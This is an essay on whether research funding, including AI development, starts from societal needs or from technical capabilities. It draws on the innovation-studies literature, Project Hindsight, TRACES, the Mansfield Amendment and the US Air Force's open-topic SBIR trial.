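# Starting from societal needs or from capabilities when steering AI development

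## Two ways to set priorities for research

Governments, companies and charities that fund research can set priorities in two broad ways. They can start from a problem people have and look for a solution, or they can start from a technology, ask what engineers could get it to do next, and look for uses afterwards. Scholars of innovation have argued since the 1960s about which approach accounts for more of the world's useful inventions, and the people who fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice.

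Doctors at a hospital that screens women for breast cancer might want to miss fewer tumours. Software could help, but so might a second radiologist reading every image, a better X-ray machine or more frequent appointments. Researchers at a laboratory that builds large AI models might instead want their next model to be more capable than the last, and consider more data, more computing power and new training methods. They expect uses to turn up later, quite possibly in hospitals. Both efforts could put the same program on the same radiologist's screen. But the hospital would have judged it by cancers found and the laboratory by scores on general tests, so the laboratory might never have found out if the program were poor at reading mammograms.

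Much of the academic dispute came from using a few words loosely. A *need* is a problem that people or institutions have, whether or not anyone can pay to have it solved. *Demand*, in the economist's sense, is a need with a buyer who is able and willing to pay. Someone with a rare disease in a poor country has a pressing need but almost no demand. A *capability* is something a system can do, such as recognising objects in photographs or writing working code, described without reference to any particular use. Research priorities are *needs-first* if they come from a stated problem and *capabilities-first* if they come from what the technology could do next.

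*Technology push* is the view that advances in knowledge drive innovation. The term also covers policies that support those advances, such as research grants and tax credits for research spending. *Demand pull* is the view that expected use or sales drive innovation. Its policies work through buyers, such as subsidies, prizes, or a government's promise to buy a vaccine that does not yet exist. Needs-first research does not have to involve demand pull. For example, a government can pay scientists to work on a disease whose sufferers will never be able to afford the drug. Economists call this *mission-oriented research* because the funder sets the goal.

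The hospital's wish also combines a requirement and a specification, which engineers keep separate. A *requirement* is what must be true in the world once a system is in use, in this case that fewer women go home with an undetected cancer. A *specification* is what the system itself must do to bring that about, such as flagging a given share of tumours on a given kind of image with at most a set number of false alarms. The software can meet its specification while the hospital's requirement fails, because the radiologists ignore the flags or the women most at risk never come in.

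### Bush and the linear model

The best-known case for letting researchers choose their own subjects is *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the President by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime science. Bush argued that new products and processes depend on new principles, which come from basic research. "Basic scientific research is scientific capital," he wrote, and the United States could no longer count on Europe to supply it. By his figures, yearly research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million between 1930 and 1940, while spending by colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. He wanted a new federal agency to pay for research in universities and leave them in charge of its staff, methods and scope.

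Bush admitted that most wartime research had applied existing knowledge to the problems of war. This seems to support starting from needs, since the armed forces had said what they wanted and the scientists had supplied it. He answered that such work draws down the stock of basic knowledge, and that only universities and a few research institutes devote most of their effort to adding to it.

The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, traces the later doctrine to two claims in the report: that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that basic research sets the pace of technological progress. Washington divided the work Bush had wanted one agency to do. Nuclear research went to the Atomic Energy Commission, military science to the Department of Defense and medicine to the National Institutes of Health. When the National Science Foundation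 opened in 1950, it was left with the narrower job of funding mostly pure science in universities. The doctrine was more successful than the plan for the agency. According to Stokes, the scientists had wanted public money without public control, and after that plan failed, the doctrine was their best remaining way to get it.

This led to what people now call the *linear model*, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, then to production, and then to diffusion. Bush drew no such diagram. The historian Benoît Godin (2006) notes in *The Linear model of innovation* that nobody had documented where the sequence came from. He credits W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who split innovation into steps in the 1940s and 1950s. The model implied that funding science would eventually produce useful things.

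### Schmookler's railroads

*Pushes and Pulls* (Godin and Lane, 2013) traces the opposite view to the 1960s, when people in several disciplines began to look at innovation from the buyer's side. Its most important evidence came from the economist Jacob Schmookler, who thought the push account failed to explain why useful ideas appear so long after the knowledge that makes them possible, and why only some of the possible ideas ever appear. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge as Determinants*, Schmookler (1962) proposed that the main explanation for both is what inventors and their backers expect to earn and spend.

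In his clearest test, Schmookler compared a century of American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. At most turning points, patents changed direction one to three years after investment did. Patent offices take a year or two to grant a patent, so the inventing probably happened at about the same time as the investing.

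Schmookler also tested whether the causation ran the other way, with each wave of inventions giving the railroads something new to invest in. If it had, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, a full cycle after patents, but it peaked around 1910. The lengths of the patent and investment cycles also matched better within the same period than across successive ones. He found that scientific discoveries had played no obvious part in triggering the important inventions in the four industries he covered, which were railroads, farming, paper making and oil refining. Discoveries had sometimes made inventions possible, especially in refining and paper making, which depended on chemistry. He conceded that hybrid corn, which he had left out, might have made science look more important.

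Schmookler's 1966 book was a broader study. According to *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982), he took up to 23 industries and counted the patents on equipment that each would use, whoever had invented it. The number of patents rose almost in proportion to the industry's investment, with an r² (the share of variation in one that goes along with variation in the other) of 0.85 to 0.92. When he instead counted patents by the industry that had *produced* them and compared these with that industry's sales, r² fell to about 0.43. He attributed the difference to knowledge, since firms in chemistry or electronics can invent more per dollar of sales than others can. On his account, industries with a lot of knowledge make inventions for the industries that will pay for them.

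This is a better theory than the slogan that necessity is the mother of invention. But in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg pointed out that Schmookler had in effect assumed, wrongly, that money can produce an invention equally easily in any industry. Physics limits an engine's efficiency, however much demand there is for a better one.

### The critique of 1979

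Other researchers meanwhile asked firms where particular innovations had come from, and most of them emphasized demand. Myers and Marquis reported in 1969 that about three-quarters of the innovations they had studied were responses to demand. Utterback, pooling earlier studies in 1974, put the share at 60 to 80 percent. The British project SAPPHO matched successful innovations with failed ones and found that the successful firms had paid more attention to their users. Project Hindsight had reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon's weapons.

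Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed eight of the most cited studies and concluded that the findings were seriously flawed, often invalid, and a poor guide for policy. Their main complaint was that the definition of "demand" in most of the studies was too broad and covered influences that belonged elsewhere. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, described this as a confusion between market demand and human wants, which are unlimited. Any product that sells must satisfy some want, so on the loose definition every success is a case of demand pull, and the theory cannot be disproved.

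The three-quarters share reported by Myers and Marquis depends heavily on the definition used. According to Chidamber and Kon, it combines the 45 percent of cases in which market factors were the main stimulus with another 30 percent in which manufacturing considerations were. But a firm that changes a product because it has found a cheaper way to make it is responding to its own production process at least as much as to its customers. Without the manufacturing cases, the share falls to 45 percent.

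Mowery and Rosenberg wanted a stricter test, which required evidence of a shift in the demand curve, the schedule of how much buyers would take at each price. Suppose a new process halves the cost of a chemical and sales double. Buyers are taking more only because it is cheaper, so the change came from the technology and the demand curve has not moved. Demand pull in the strict sense means that buyers would now take more at the *old* price, and that firms innovated in response. Few of the studies had looked for this.

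They also objected to how researchers had picked their cases. Most had started from innovations already known to be commercial successes, which by definition had customers. Langrish and colleagues, in a British study of 1972, drew their cases from firms that had applied for a Queen's Award, and firms whose inventions had failed had little reason to apply. SAPPHO improved on this by including failures. But as Chidamber and Kon observe, both members of each pair were competing for the same market, so an invention with no market yet could hardly have been included. Interviews add another bias, because managers tend to credit a success to their own reading of the market. When members of Langrish's group gave one another identical facts about an innovation and asked where it had originated, they got different answers.

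AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a short summary of the article, also lists the systematic omission of basic research among its main criticisms. Asking a project team about the last few years will not uncover a laboratory finding from decades before. Chidamber and Kon give the example of high-fructose corn syrup, a cheap sweetener and a great commercial success. A researcher named Casey traced its history through forty years of journals and industry records and found that it came out of medical research on cell metabolism, in which nobody had been looking for a sweetener.

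Both authors held that demand is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because a product fails if nobody will pay for it. Concorde could cross the Atlantic in about half the time a Boeing 747 took, but its fuel cost per passenger mile was at least 15 times as high, and too few travellers would pay for the difference. Demand is not sufficient because people can want something for a long time without getting it. People with tuberculosis wanted a cure for centuries before the first effective drug arrived in the 1940s. They wanted it about as much in 1840 as in 1940, so demand cannot explain when the drug arrived.

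If demand produces whatever innovations people need, a government can stop paying for basic research and lose nothing. Mowery and Rosenberg feared that governments would draw this conclusion.

### Scherer's retest

Schmookler's work largely avoids the complaint about loose definitions, because he measured investment in dollars instead of asking people what had inspired them. His sample was a greater weakness, since it was small and leaned towards old industries such as textiles, lumber and paper. F. M. Scherer, an economist at Northwestern University, repeated the test on a much broader sample. Four students, including an organic chemist and an electrical engineer, read 15,112 patents that 443 large American companies had received between June 1976 and March 1977. Using 245 categories of manufacturing, they assigned each patent to the industry it came from and the industries likely to use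 it.

The pattern also held for production equipment, but less tightly. Investment by the industries that used the equipment explained about 54 percent of the variation in patents, and 10 percent more investment went with only about 7 percent more patents. The link was weak for industrial materials, where buyers' spending explained between 15 and 20 percent of the variation.

Among the inventing industries, sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in the number of patents produced. Before running any numbers, Scherer had sorted these industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their knowledge to be. When he let the relationship between sales and patents differ by group, the share explained rose to 81 percent. An extra million dollars of sales went with roughly eight times as many patents in electronics as in the mechanical industries that served as his baseline.

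That jump probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. An economist in 1981 could have known without a regression that electronics firms took out a lot of patents, and patent counts partly reflect the habits of an industry. Car makers in the sample spent $3.55 million on research for each patent, compared with an average of $588,000. Still, it is hard to avoid Scherer's own conclusion that an adequate account of technological change needs both demand and opportunity.

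### Feedback at every stage

The most influential account of how needs and capabilities fit together came in 1986 from the engineer Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg. *An Overview of Innovation* criticises the linear model for leaving out feedback from users, sales and failed tests, which is needed because nobody gets a design right first time. It also objects that the model puts research at the start, when most innovation begins with a design and with knowledge that people in the firm already have. Kline and Rosenberg's favourite example is the bicycle, which would not exist if innovation always started with science. An expert in dynamics had recently tried and failed to analyse the stability of a bicycle with a rider on it, a century after the bicycle was invented.

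Their replacement is the *chain-linked model*. Its central chain runs from a potential market to an invention or design, then to detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally distribution and marketing. Information flows back from every stage to the one before it, and from users to the start. Research sits alongside the chain. Designers who hit a problem first use what they already know, then ask colleagues, then search the literature, then consult outside experts. They commission new research only when all of that fails. New science occasionally creates a whole industry, as it did with semiconductors and lasers, and new products give scientists instruments, such as the microscope Pasteur used.

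Kline and Rosenberg call arguments over push and pull "artificial" because every need that enters the chain leads to a new design, and every successful design changes what people want next. Synthetic rubber depended on both push and pull. Chemists had finished most of the basic science before the First World War, but for decades almost nobody wanted it because natural rubber was cheap. When the Second World War cut off the supply of natural rubber, demand shifted in the strict sense Mowery and Rosenberg had asked for, and the product followed because the chemistry was already known.

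Most scholars have since come to a similar position. *Technology Push and Demand Pull Perspectives in Innovation Studies*, a statistical review of the most influential articles, treats technology and demand as joint sources of innovation and asks which skills let a firm match one to the other. In 1991 Rosenberg wrote, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead," a line reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022). *In defence of the linear model* (2010) dissents, accepting some of the criticisms but arguing that many others rest on loose readings of the model. That seems fair up to a point, since Kline and Rosenberg themselves accepted that research sometimes comes first and that those cases can be revolutionary.

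Although the two approaches are complementary, a funder still has to decide who states the problem, who chooses the means, and when each happens. Under Bush's plan, scientists would have done both and the public would have paid. In Schmookler's railroad example, companies with money to invest in effect set the problem, and anyone with a good idea could try to solve it. The hospital with missed cancers states a problem and leaves the means open.

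The choice of starting point doesn't determine how basic the research will be. Stokes's example is Louis Pasteur, who worked on silkworm disease, spoiled wine and anthrax in sheep because farmers and producers had those problems, and who laid the foundations of microbiology in doing so. Stokes asks separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Both were true of Pasteur's work, while the physicist Niels Bohr sought only understanding and Thomas Edison only use.

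Timing is harder. Kline and Rosenberg warn against planning a radical project in detail, because the first design is often hopelessly wrong and solving one problem tends to uncover another. They advise fixing the goals and a rough budget early and putting off the expensive commitments. That favours stating the need early and choosing the means late, which only works if there are means to choose from. In the case of rubber, they existed because chemists had done the work decades before anyone needed it.

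### Three questions about AI

Starting from needs raises three questions for AI. Does it change which systems get built? Does it change how people write safety requirements? Can it restrain a general-capability race, in which firms or states compete to have the most capable general-purpose models first?

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that its makers did not build for any one use. The same language model can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a scan result. Economists have long used the term *general-purpose technology* for inventions like this that many industries take up, that keep improving, and that set off further invention among their users. Electricity is the usual example, and the computer is another. In 1986, Kline and Rosenberg were already calling the computer a general-purpose tool, useful in nearly every sector.

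Such technologies are hard to plan from a list of needs, because many of those needs do not exist yet. Chidamber and Kon recall that IBM, when it was creating the computer, underestimated the eventual market by many orders of magnitude. People came to want new ways of handling information only after they had the machine. Such technologies are also hard to capture in statistics. Scherer had to drop 34 percent of the patents in his sample because their uses were too broad to assign to any particular set of industries, so the best quantitative evidence for demand pull leaves out the inventions that most resemble a general-purpose model.

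A similar problem arises in safety regulation. Much product-safety law is based on a system's *intended purpose*, the use for which its provider supplies it. A regulator can ask what must be true in a screening clinic that uses cancer-detecting software, but it is much less clear what to ask of a model that might be used in a clinic, a bank or a school. One alternative is to impose extra safety duties on any model that reaches a *capability threshold*, whatever its use. The threshold can be a level of ability or a proxy for it, such as the amount of computing used in training.

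The race to build more capable general models is hard to classify. A laboratory in that race can justify its work by almost any need, such as curing cancer, and it will often be right that a more capable model would help. But if every need supports the same next step, needs don't affect what the laboratory builds. Mowery and Rosenberg found the same fault in studies from the 1970s, which defined "need" so broadly that every innovation met one.

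## Project Hindsight, TRACES and the Pentagon's retreat from university science

Between 1946 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and by the mid-1960s its administrators faced awkward questions about what the money had bought. One suggestion was that the armed forces could cut their own research and rely on the work of the National Science Foundation and the space agency, NASA. In 1965 Harold Brown, who ran defence research, ordered a large study to find out where useful inventions come from.

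The study, Project Hindsight, worked backwards from finished weapons. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined 20 recent systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a torpedo, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. In each system, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the designer where each innovation had come from, then asked each source the same question until they reached whoever had the idea first.

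Each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, counted as one "event". The teams had about three months per weapon and identified 710 events, which they thought was a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

### Who set the problem and who solved it

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, classes 91 percent of the events as technology, such as a new rocket propellant or a cheaper way to make transistors, and 9 percent as science. Chalmers Sherwin, the Pentagon official who had the idea for the project, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed it, broke the science down further in the journal *Science* in 1967. Only 0.3 percent of all events, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge, with no assigned problem.

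Most of the useful work started from a need. In 61 percent of events, the researchers were trying to meet the requirements of a specific system, and more than 85 percent of the technological events happened after a group of engineers had defined the problem.

But the people with the problem rarely specified the solution. In 85 percent of cases they brought a fundamental problem to a researcher or a group, who came up with a new solution. They called someone in to make an existing solution work in fewer than 5 percent. The most widely used science in the sample concerned information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding the weapons designers back. Radar engineers, for example, were struggling to extract information from their signals, which led to research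 on the theory of filters and then to much better radars.

Isenson also found that several important scientific contributions had come from people who were not recognised experts. In the cases he sampled, the researchers had disagreed with their peers about the best approach, moved elsewhere and found new funding. He concluded that every field needs more than one funder. This qualifies the case for starting from needs, because a single funder who states the problem well can still back the wrong people to solve it.

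### A sentence changes before release

Scientists who depended on federal money for basic research disliked the result. The Pentagon circulated a preliminary report to other agencies in 1966, and the National Science Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology expressed concern. The journalist Daniel Greenberg, who covered the dispute for *Science*, compared the wording of the draft and the released version. The draft concluded that in the systems studied "the contributions from recent undirected research in science was very small". In the released version, the contributions from recent science "were greatest when the effort was oriented".

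Both sentences are consistent with the data, but the first gives a reader grounds to cut the budget for undirected research, while the second reads as advice on how to manage that research. The final report is even more cautious. Its preface says that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and affirms the Department's commitment to funding it.

Some of that caution was justified, because the method left a lot of science out. The teams counted only work done after the Second World War. They also counted only what was new in each weapon compared with its predecessor, which excluded any knowledge used in both. Isenson admitted that a count of the times engineers had used Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would far exceed the number of recent events. He wrote that undirected research had been of immense value on a scale of 50 years or more.

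The time limit mattered more for undirected research than for directed research. The median delay between a discovery in directed basic research and its use in a weapon was nine years. For undirected research, the delay could be 20 years or more, about as long as the period the teams examined.

Counting also gave every event the same weight. Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, objected that one of the few events from basic science was the transistor, which changed what engineers could build into almost any weapon. In a simple count, the transistor counts no more than an improved torpedo part. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded part of this, noting that basic science had rarely contributed directly, but that its direct contributions had been comparatively valuable, as in solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons.

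### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute in Chicago. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), follows five civilian innovations back to their origins: the oral contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics then used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid.

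The TRACES researchers included events from before 1945, some as early as the 1850s. They traced ferrites back to work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and followed their development through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Activity peaked in the 1930s, and ferrites were first used commercially in computers in the early 1950s.

TRACES sorted events into three classes. *Non-mission research* sought knowledge without special regard for its application. *Mission-oriented research* developed information for a specific application before a prototype existed. The third class was development and application. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research. Like Vannevar Bush, the researchers compared basic science to capital.

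They also dated the events. Thirty years before an innovation appeared, 30 percent of its non-mission research had already happened. The share was 70 percent twenty years before and 85 percent ten years before. Mission-oriented research came later: 22, 38 and 62 percent of it had happened at the same three points.

### How the cutoff changes the answer

With these dates, we can isolate the effect of a cutoff. Suppose 100 events led to an innovation, of which 70 were non-mission research, 20 were mission-oriented research and 10 were development. Suppose also that the research followed the timing found in the Foundation's study, and that all the development took place in the last ten years before the innovation.

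Someone who traces the whole history will report that 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, and may well conclude that the government should let scientists follow their curiosity. Someone who stops 20 years back will find only 30 percent of the non-mission events, which is 21, along with 62 percent of the mission-oriented events, which is about 12, and all 10 development events. Non-mission research is then 48 percent of the total, so most of the events came from people with a use in mind. With a ten-year limit, its share falls to 37 percent. All these counts are correct and describe the same innovation, and they differ only in how far back they go.

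The cutoff cannot explain the whole disagreement. By the same arithmetic, the Foundation's method would attribute close to half of all events to non-mission research even with a 20-year limit, while Hindsight attributed 0.3 percent to undirected science.

The two studies examined very different inventions. Most of Hindsight's systems were improved versions of weapons the military already had. Minuteman II, for example, replaced Minuteman I, and engineers had good reason to know what was wrong with the older missile. The Foundation's researchers chose new inventions and stopped when each first appeared, so they left out the later engineering that improves a product. They may also have defined non-mission research more loosely. Each team sorted its own events, and the Foundation's researchers could easily have counted a study of a new material as non-mission research where Hindsight's teams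 would have called it technology.

The dates of Hindsight's events give some support to its 20-year limit. The number of events fell steadily going back more than about five years before a weapon's development. If the limit had hidden a great deal of relevant work, the number should have stayed high towards the edge of the period. Twenty years was probably enough for improvements to an existing missile, but it would have been far too short for the first missile or the first computer.

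Each agency also got an answer that suited it. Project Hindsight found that the Pentagon had directly paid for about 85 percent of the new knowledge in its weapons, though other agencies and industry had provided around 40 percent of the country's spending in the same areas. TRACES found that innovation began with non-mission research, which the Foundation funded.

### The missing failures

Both studies start from successes, as did most of the surveys of firms that Mowery and Rosenberg criticised, and tracing those successes further back does not solve this problem. Isenson admitted this, and added that an environment that had produced successes would not guarantee more of them.

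Hindsight attributed two of 710 useful events to undirected research, but this count is not enough to show whether such research is worth funding. A funder would also need to know how many undirected projects the Pentagon had paid for, how much they had cost, and how often directed projects had failed. If undirected research had received a tiny share of the money, two events might be a respectable return. The many successes of directed research could likewise reflect many attempts.

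Tracing also cannot show what would have happened without the money. A designer may credit a particular laboratory with an idea that another laboratory would have had a year later. Much of what universities contribute never shows up as an event. Universities supplied only about 7 percent of the new technology early in the period, but more than nine in ten of the people Hindsight's teams identified had degrees in science or engineering. Isenson thought training them was one of the main returns on undirected research.

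Over the next few years the United States largely withdrew that support, which was the only way to find out what it had been worth.

### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s many students and academics opposed the Vietnam War, and military funding had become a target on American campuses. Some politicians objected instead to the military paying for general science. According to The Portal Wiki, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had become a major sponsor of computer science, materials science and the behavioural sciences, often with no clear military purpose. Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, argued that Congress should fund general science through civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation rather than the defence budget.

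The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required research funded by the Department of Defense to have a direct relationship to a specific military function. This was an unusually strict version of starting from needs. A researcher working on the theory of filters could explain how the results might help radar in general, but might not be able to tie them to a specific function. Hindsight had found that much of the best science was of this kind, close to the designers' problems but independent of any one weapon, and a strict reading of the amendment would have put funding for some of it in doubt.

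It is unclear how much work the rule itself excluded. Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, activists who opposed military research on campus, concluded in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (1974) that the Pentagon had designed its research programmes intelligently to meet projected military needs. If they were right, most projects could have satisfied the rule with a better-written justification.

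The cuts were a larger and broader change than the amendment. Defence funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. The amendment was one cause among several, along with the protests and the view that civilian agencies should pay for science. Relations between the Pentagon and universities had also begun to sour before 1969. George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, told a symposium in 1980 that they had been strong and healthy up through the early sixties, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. Because the relevance rule and the cuts came together, and a smaller budget can end even projects that satisfy such a rule, the history of the 1970s is mostly evidence about the loss of money.

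### After the money went

Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, provide the best evidence on what followed. Between 1945 and 1970, the Department had been the most important funder of American university research in the physical sciences and engineering. The researchers compare young scientists who had Department funding in 1970 with their peers, and follow the technologies that depended most on the fields it had supported.

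The funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, and many went to industry, where some became more likely to patent. Across the research system, the cuts led to fewer university scientists, fewer PhDs and less published research. The extra patents did not make up for these losses. In technologies related to the affected fields, innovation that drew on science appears to have declined overall, and the American lead in those fields narrowed.

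Comparing scientists with and without defence funding in the same years helps rule out causes that affected everyone, such as a weak economy. It does less to rule out problems specific to the fields the Pentagon funded, which the Pentagon did not choose at random. The comparison is still far better than anything available in the 1960s, because it includes people whose research came to nothing.

The military lost out too. Fewer new PhDs went to work in the defence industry, as Hindsight's emphasis on training would suggest. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined over a long period. A plausible explanation is that the scientists who moved to industry put their knowledge to use there, while universities trained fewer people to replace them. This pattern fits well with Bush's warning that applied work uses up a stock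 of basic knowledge.

The results do not show the value of undirected science as such. The Pentagon had a mission, and much of the university research it funded was probably directed. Its retreat removed both directed and undirected research, so the study cannot separate the value of letting scientists choose their subjects from the value of a generous and well-informed funder. ARPA continued to fund universities and computing, and in the 1980s its Strategic Computing programme tied AI research to named military applications.

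Because the damage to defence patents was delayed, the cutoff problem arises again, this time looking forwards. An official who checked the patents a few years after the cuts could have accurately reported that pushing scientists towards industry had produced more military technology for less money, and might reasonably have recommended cutting further.

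## The US Air Force's trial of open research topics

Project Hindsight and TRACES looked only at successes. A US Air Force trial allows a better test because its records include firms that lost. In 2018 the Air Force began to run two kinds of research competition side by side. Officials described the product they wanted in Conventional competitions, while firms in Open competitions could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of winning and losing firms and follows both for at least three years. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force.

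### What the Air Force asked for

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) funded the trial. Congress set up SBIR in 1982, and 11 federal agencies now run it for firms with up to 500 employees. A Phase I award pays for a feasibility study, and a larger Phase II award pays for a prototype. SBIR does not pay for the final product, so a technology reaches the armed forces only if some part of the Department of Defense signs a separate contract for it.

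Many firms never got that far. Critics spoke of "SBIR mills", firms that won repeated awards but had little interest in selling a product. According to Howell and colleagues, firms that had won no awards in the previous three years received only 20 to 25 percent of the Department's Phase I money during the 2010s.

Conventional topics were highly specific, such as "Safe, Large-Format Lithium-ion (Li-ion) Batteries for ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles). Winners received about $150,000 for nine months' work.

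Open topics did not specify a technology. The first one (text in HigherGov's *Open Call for Innovative Defense-Related Dual-Purpose Technologies/Solutions*, 2018) invited firms to find out whether products that had proved their value in the commercial market could solve an Air Force problem. Winners received about $50,000 for three months and had to produce a report. The Air Force did not promise to buy anything, whereas governments have made purchase promises for vaccines.

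### Firms just above and just below the line

Firms that win research money often do better afterwards than firms that lose, but they might have done so anyway, since officials try to pick the strongest. Howell and colleagues addressed this with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff.

Evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals in each competition, and funded them in order until the money ran out. Suppose it had enough money to fund 40 of 100 proposals. The firms ranked 40th and 41st are probably about equally good, since one slightly more generous evaluator could have reversed their positions, but only the first got an award. If firms just above the cutoff go on to do much better than firms just below it, the award is the most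 likely reason.

The design would fail if officials could raise a favoured firm's score above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and those on either side had similar ages, sizes and patent records. The evaluators also disagreed a lot. Among applicants, 81 percent either lost with at least one sub-score higher than a winner's or won with at least one lower than a loser's.

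The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied for the first time between 2017 and 2019, of which 1,056 entered Open competitions and 1,227 entered Conventional ones. The estimates use all of these firms but give more weight to those near a cutoff. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the two nearest firms on each side of each cutoff.

### The effects of winning

The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of reaching each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points.

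| Outcome | Average for all applicants | Winning an Open award | Winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | about +12 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| At least two further SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

The negative effects of Conventional awards on contracts and venture capital are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the negative effect on patents is only weakly significant. The clearest effect of a Conventional award was to help a firm win more awards. That effect is also weak in this sample but firmer in the Conventional competitions of 2003 to 2016, where it was 5.7 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on the other outcomes in those years either, so Open competitions probably did not cause the poor results after 2018 by drawing away the best projects.

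The direction of the Open results is more certain than their size. Based on its p-value, the effect on contracts could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 21 points. All the evidence on Open awards comes from only six competitions, against 328 Conventional ones. The researchers ran a test designed for small samples on the firms closest to the line. It showed that if awards made no difference, a gap in contracts between the two programmes at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 5 to 7 percent of the time.

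Howell and colleagues think a $50,000 Phase I award matters so much because firms use it to show investors and other parts of the Department that their products have a military use. Phase II awards, which average about $830,000, add to the attraction.

The result for venture capital is harder to interpret because in later rounds the Air Force offered to match private investment in Phase II, which gave firms a direct reason to raise it. An effect remained when the researchers left out investments the Air Force had matched. But in the rounds without matching, which covered only 235 firms, the estimate was not statistically significant.

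Individual success stories are less useful than the comparison. Howell and colleagues mention Aevum, a rocket company that won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, before the award's three-month study was due to end. The study can hardly have been the main reason for the contract. They also mention Anduril, a military technology company whose first federal contract, by their account, was an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023, Anduril had won at least $756 million in defence contracts, but it already had venture backing when it won the award and might have succeeded without it.

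### Did Open topics just attract different firms?

The two competitions drew different applicants. Nearly 10 percent of Open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 percent of Conventional applicants. Open applicants were also more often based around San Francisco, Boston or New York. Dillon, summarising a federal audit, reports that about 43 percent of Open awardees had no previous federal contracts, against 14 percent of Conventional awardees. If awards simply do more for young, ambitious firms, the Air Force could have recruited those firms and kept its narrow topics.

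Howell and colleagues checked this in three ways. They first adjusted for each firm's age, size and field of technology, which barely changed the results. They then split the sample, which was a better test because adjusting for age cannot show whether awards help young firms more than old ones. The advantage of Open awards in winning defence contracts was clearest among older and larger firms, the opposite of what the recruitment theory predicts. The theory fits the venture capital results better, because the whole advantage there came from younger firms.

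They then looked at 507 firms that had applied to Conventional topics before 2018 and later entered an Open competition. Winning an Open award raised these firms' chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points and their chance of a highly original patent by about 11. Winning Conventional awards had brought the same firms no measurable gain, although that estimate is very imprecise. This rules out the simplest version of the recruitment theory. A firm may still have saved its most promising project for the Open call, but that would mean none of the narrow topics had suited the project.

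The last check covered only the Conventional programme, where some topics were vaguer than others. The researchers used software to measure how much the proposals for each topic differed in content, and counted a topic as vague if they differed a lot. One of the narrowest topics was "Landing Gear Fatigue Model K Modification". One of the vaguest was for a wearable device to characterise chemical hazards.

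Winning an award in a narrower topic lowered a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points. In the vaguest third of topics, winning raised that chance by about 4 points, a difference of 7.4 points. Winners in vague topics also did somewhat better at getting defence contracts, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for firms' characteristics. There was no difference in venture capital.

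I find this the most informative of the three checks, even though its results are the smallest, because the Open programme changed much more than the wording of the topics.

Open awards were smaller and shorter than Conventional ones, and a separate office, AFWERX, ran them. *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that in 2023 the Air Force issued 98 percent of its Open awards within the recommended time, but only 36 percent of its Conventional ones. A start-up may value a quick decision as much as a free choice of subject. Speed is unlikely to explain the difference between vague and narrow Conventional topics, because both went through the same system.

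In a worst-case calculation, hidden differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital between Open and Conventional awards.

### Specifying a problem and specifying a solution

GAO defines a conventional topic as one in which the agency defines the need and firms propose solutions, and an open topic as one in which firms do both. These definitions seem to support a conclusion one could also draw from the trial, that a buyer should stop stating its needs.

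The Air Force's Conventional topics usually specified what to build, rather than just what was wrong and how anyone would know it had been fixed. The problem behind the battery topic was presumably that a missile needs a safe supply of electricity. But the title specified lithium-ion batteries, so a firm with a safer battery of another kind had little reason to apply.

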